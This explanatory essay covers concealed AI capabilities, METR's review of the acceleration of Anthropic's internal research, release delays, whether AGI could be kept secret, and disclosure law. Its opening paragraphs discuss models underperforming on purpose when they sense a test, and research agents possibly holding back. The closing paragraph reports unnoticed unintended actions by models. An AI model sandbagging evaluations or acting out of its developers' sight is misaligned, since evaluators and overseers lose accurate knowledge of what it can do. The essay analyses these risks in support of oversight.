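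A model could avoid most of these difficulties by hiding an ability only when someone is testing for it, and it may have some idea of when that is. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests. If customers use the ability every day, as they do with programming, they will notice that the model does better for them than its scores suggest. But few customers ask for dangerous abilities, and developers try to block those who do, so there may be no record of everyday use to compare with the test.

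Open-ended research lies somewhere between the two. Many people want models to do it, but they often cannot tell how good the work could have been. A model that was holding back might also have produced the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Poor judgement is the likelier explanation, because the agents did the engineering well when they could have done it badly. Retraining a copy of the model on a few excellent research projects and then giving it another question would help to check this.

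## Models the public has not seen

A developer may know about an ability that outsiders don't because the model is unreleased. This is much more common than a model hiding an ability from its developer by holding back in tests. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal progress that drew on several unreleased models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and let it interview about 15 employees. Anthropic declined a small number of METR's data requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access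 to the unreleased models. Any capabilities that Anthropic's tests failed to draw out would therefore also be missing from METR's figures.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally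 well.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

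Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

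Readers still have reasons to trust METR's summary, because METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. It also takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These arrangements make a slanted summary less likely, but METR could still have made honest mistakes. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the review.

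### What public models alone suggested

Outsiders had been looking for an acceleration since the spring. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of one on three of the four measures it examined. It attributed this to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, so it was probably describing an earlier acceleration than METR's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic might be starting a new one but that it was "too early to tell".

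Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was a large step up from earlier models, but a single jump and a lasting change of pace can look the same for a while. Suppose an index had been rising by one point a month until October 2025. It would have gained 12 points by April 2026 if the pace then doubled, or if the old pace continued and one unusually good model added six points. By October 2026, the gain would be 24 points in the first case and 18 in the second. Telling the two apart requires scores from the most recently trained models, and Anthropic had not released several of those models.

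Adding these models did not change the headline figure much. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the document it published with Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to including newer, unreleased models. Adding them had a bigger effect on how to interpret the figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

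They do not rule out a mixture of the two. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the scores adjusted for that gain show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may be right, in which case the public debate is about the weaker part of the evidence.

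*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR's analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests. Either way, the doubling holds for Anthropic but not for the field as a whole.

80,000 Hours reports that three of the internal models were better than any the public had seen. The review suggests that Anthropic did not yet have AGI in October, at least if AGI has to match skilled researchers. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic's own figures show Claude doing about a quarter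 of the company's research from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the company had a strong incentive to use its best models as fully as it could. It is weaker evidence about AGI under less demanding definitions, which some people think public models already meet.

### How long the delay lasts

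Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed in 2025 that about three to nine months typically pass between when a leading capability first exists and when it is announced to the public. His guess appears in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). None was public when METR published its review on 5 November. By then, Model 2 had been finished for at least three months, Model 3 for at least one month, and Model 4 for between a few days and two months. These are minimum delays because the models were still unreleased.

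Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. That model may have been one of the three. If it was Model 4, its delay was between about one and ten weeks, well below Kokotajlo's range.

The end of training is also only a rough guide to when an ability first existed, because a half-trained model may already have it. Nobody may notice the ability until employees start using the finished model. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access.

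A company can announce a model's result long before it releases the model. OpenAI published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture in the same month that its models found it. Levent Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and announced the proof 45 days after the start of his own timeline of the work. But these dates only show when somebody asked for a proof, and the model might have been able to produce one earlier. Companies also have more reason to announce a success quickly than a result that invites awkward questions.

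Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Reaching it is supposed to trigger stronger security and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Its estimate in the private version took longer to come out. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's best estimate there was just below two, and it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

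METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its initial public offering, that it has crossed the threshold. If the models had crossed it by mid-July, the public learned of it about four months later.

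So far, the evidence fits the lower end of Kokotajlo's range or falls below it. But the public misses more progress during a delay of the same length when models improve faster. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they improve as much in four months as they used to in eight. Most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came between July and November, so someone whose knowledge was four months out of date would have badly underestimated what models could do.

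### Could a company keep AGI secret?

Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months by default, and that its leaders will try to keep it secret for longer. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human at every mental task, which is far more than most definitions require. He thinks the leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition, and being shut down. While the system was secret, they could use it to build better ones.

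Developers already gain a lot from using their models internally. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, infers from the IPO filing that the company's core business plan is to automate AI research. A company that valued a model mostly for its help in building the next one would be in less of a hurry to sell it.

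The need for revenue makes it hard to keep AGI secret for many years, but not for several months. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It made a small operating loss in its latest quarter, and $70.7 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year to September 2027. It could not pay such sums for long without customers, but it can hold back its newest model and keep selling the older ones. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, which would cover almost two years of payments at this rate even with no revenue.

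Competition is probably a stronger constraint. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which suggests that neither was far ahead, at least in mathematics. If one of them withheld a much better model, it would risk losing customers to the other, and the other's next release would show the public roughly what was possible. Kokotajlo points out that rivals can know a secret that the public does not. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. But the public would stay ignorant of AGI for long only if every leading company held back at the same time, and each would have a good reason to sell first.

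The data centres would also be impossible to hide. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. An outsider can count buildings and power stations to work out how much computing a company has, but this shows only very roughly what its models can do. METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in computing power, so someone watching the data centres would have missed it.

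Employees could also reveal a secret model. Kokotajlo imagines a project in which only a few dozen people are responsible for checking whether the system can be trusted. He thinks AGI could do much of the work that would otherwise need more staff, so the project would involve fewer people than Google's secret projects Dragonfly and Maven, both of which became public after employees objected. He also expects the project's leaders to tell the White House, so that the president would regard any whistleblower as a traitor. Present practice is very different. If most of Anthropic's employees can use a model before its release, many people know how good it is.

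Insiders do share what they know, but people do not always believe them. Mowshowitz complains that insiders had been warning loudly about the speed of progress for months, and that many people, including some at METR, were still surprised by the review. An employee who cannot show any evidence may sound like a salesman, especially just before an IPO. The ability is then hardly secret, but outsiders who have heard of it have no good way to tell the claim from hype.

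Kokotajlo says secrecy would fail in one case, if a company could only train AGI by having it learn from millions of conversations with customers. Something similar could apply to learning on the job, which today's models mostly cannot do. If models can only gain this ability by practising in many different workplaces, a lot of people will see it happen, but they may not if a company can develop it by having a model work alongside its own staff.

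A company could probably keep an AGI secret for a few months, and perhaps for up to a year if its rivals were further behind than they are now. Keeping it secret for several years would be much harder, because rivals would have to fail or stay silent, employees would have to keep quiet, and investors would have to keep funding a product they could not see.

### What developers have to disclose

The law does little to shorten the delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A developer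 has to publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others.

Most duties under the European Union's AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training. But the act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that purely internal use does not count as going on the market, unless that use is essential to a product or service for other people or affects people's rights. It is debatable whether using a model to help write its successor falls under either exception. Neither law requires a developer to tell the public what an unreleased model can do.

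For now, outsiders depend on what developers choose to show them. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This contrasts sharply with the autumn review, though the pilot was about whether agents might act against their developers' wishes, a question that may require fewer trade secrets to answer.

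Anthropic has also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the company. The promise is part of the slowdown in AI development that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported his call, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz reads the IPO filing to mean that Anthropic will take in the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. METR saw mainly what Anthropic had gathered for it over 11 weeks. An evaluator who is there all year could notice a new ability within days, but the public would still learn only what the company let the evaluator publish.

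Kokotajlo would go further and require a company to publish its best internal results on every important measure once its models reached an agreed score. The company would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. He accepts that this would help some bad actors, but thinks companies exaggerate the harm, because foreign governments would probably find out anyway. His proposal would deal with a weakness in METR's review by letting researchers test the models instead of relying on the company's scores.

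All of these measures depend on the developer knowing what its models are doing. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, some of which had gone unnoticed for months. A company cannot disclose actions it has not found, and outside evaluators who rely on its records may miss them too.
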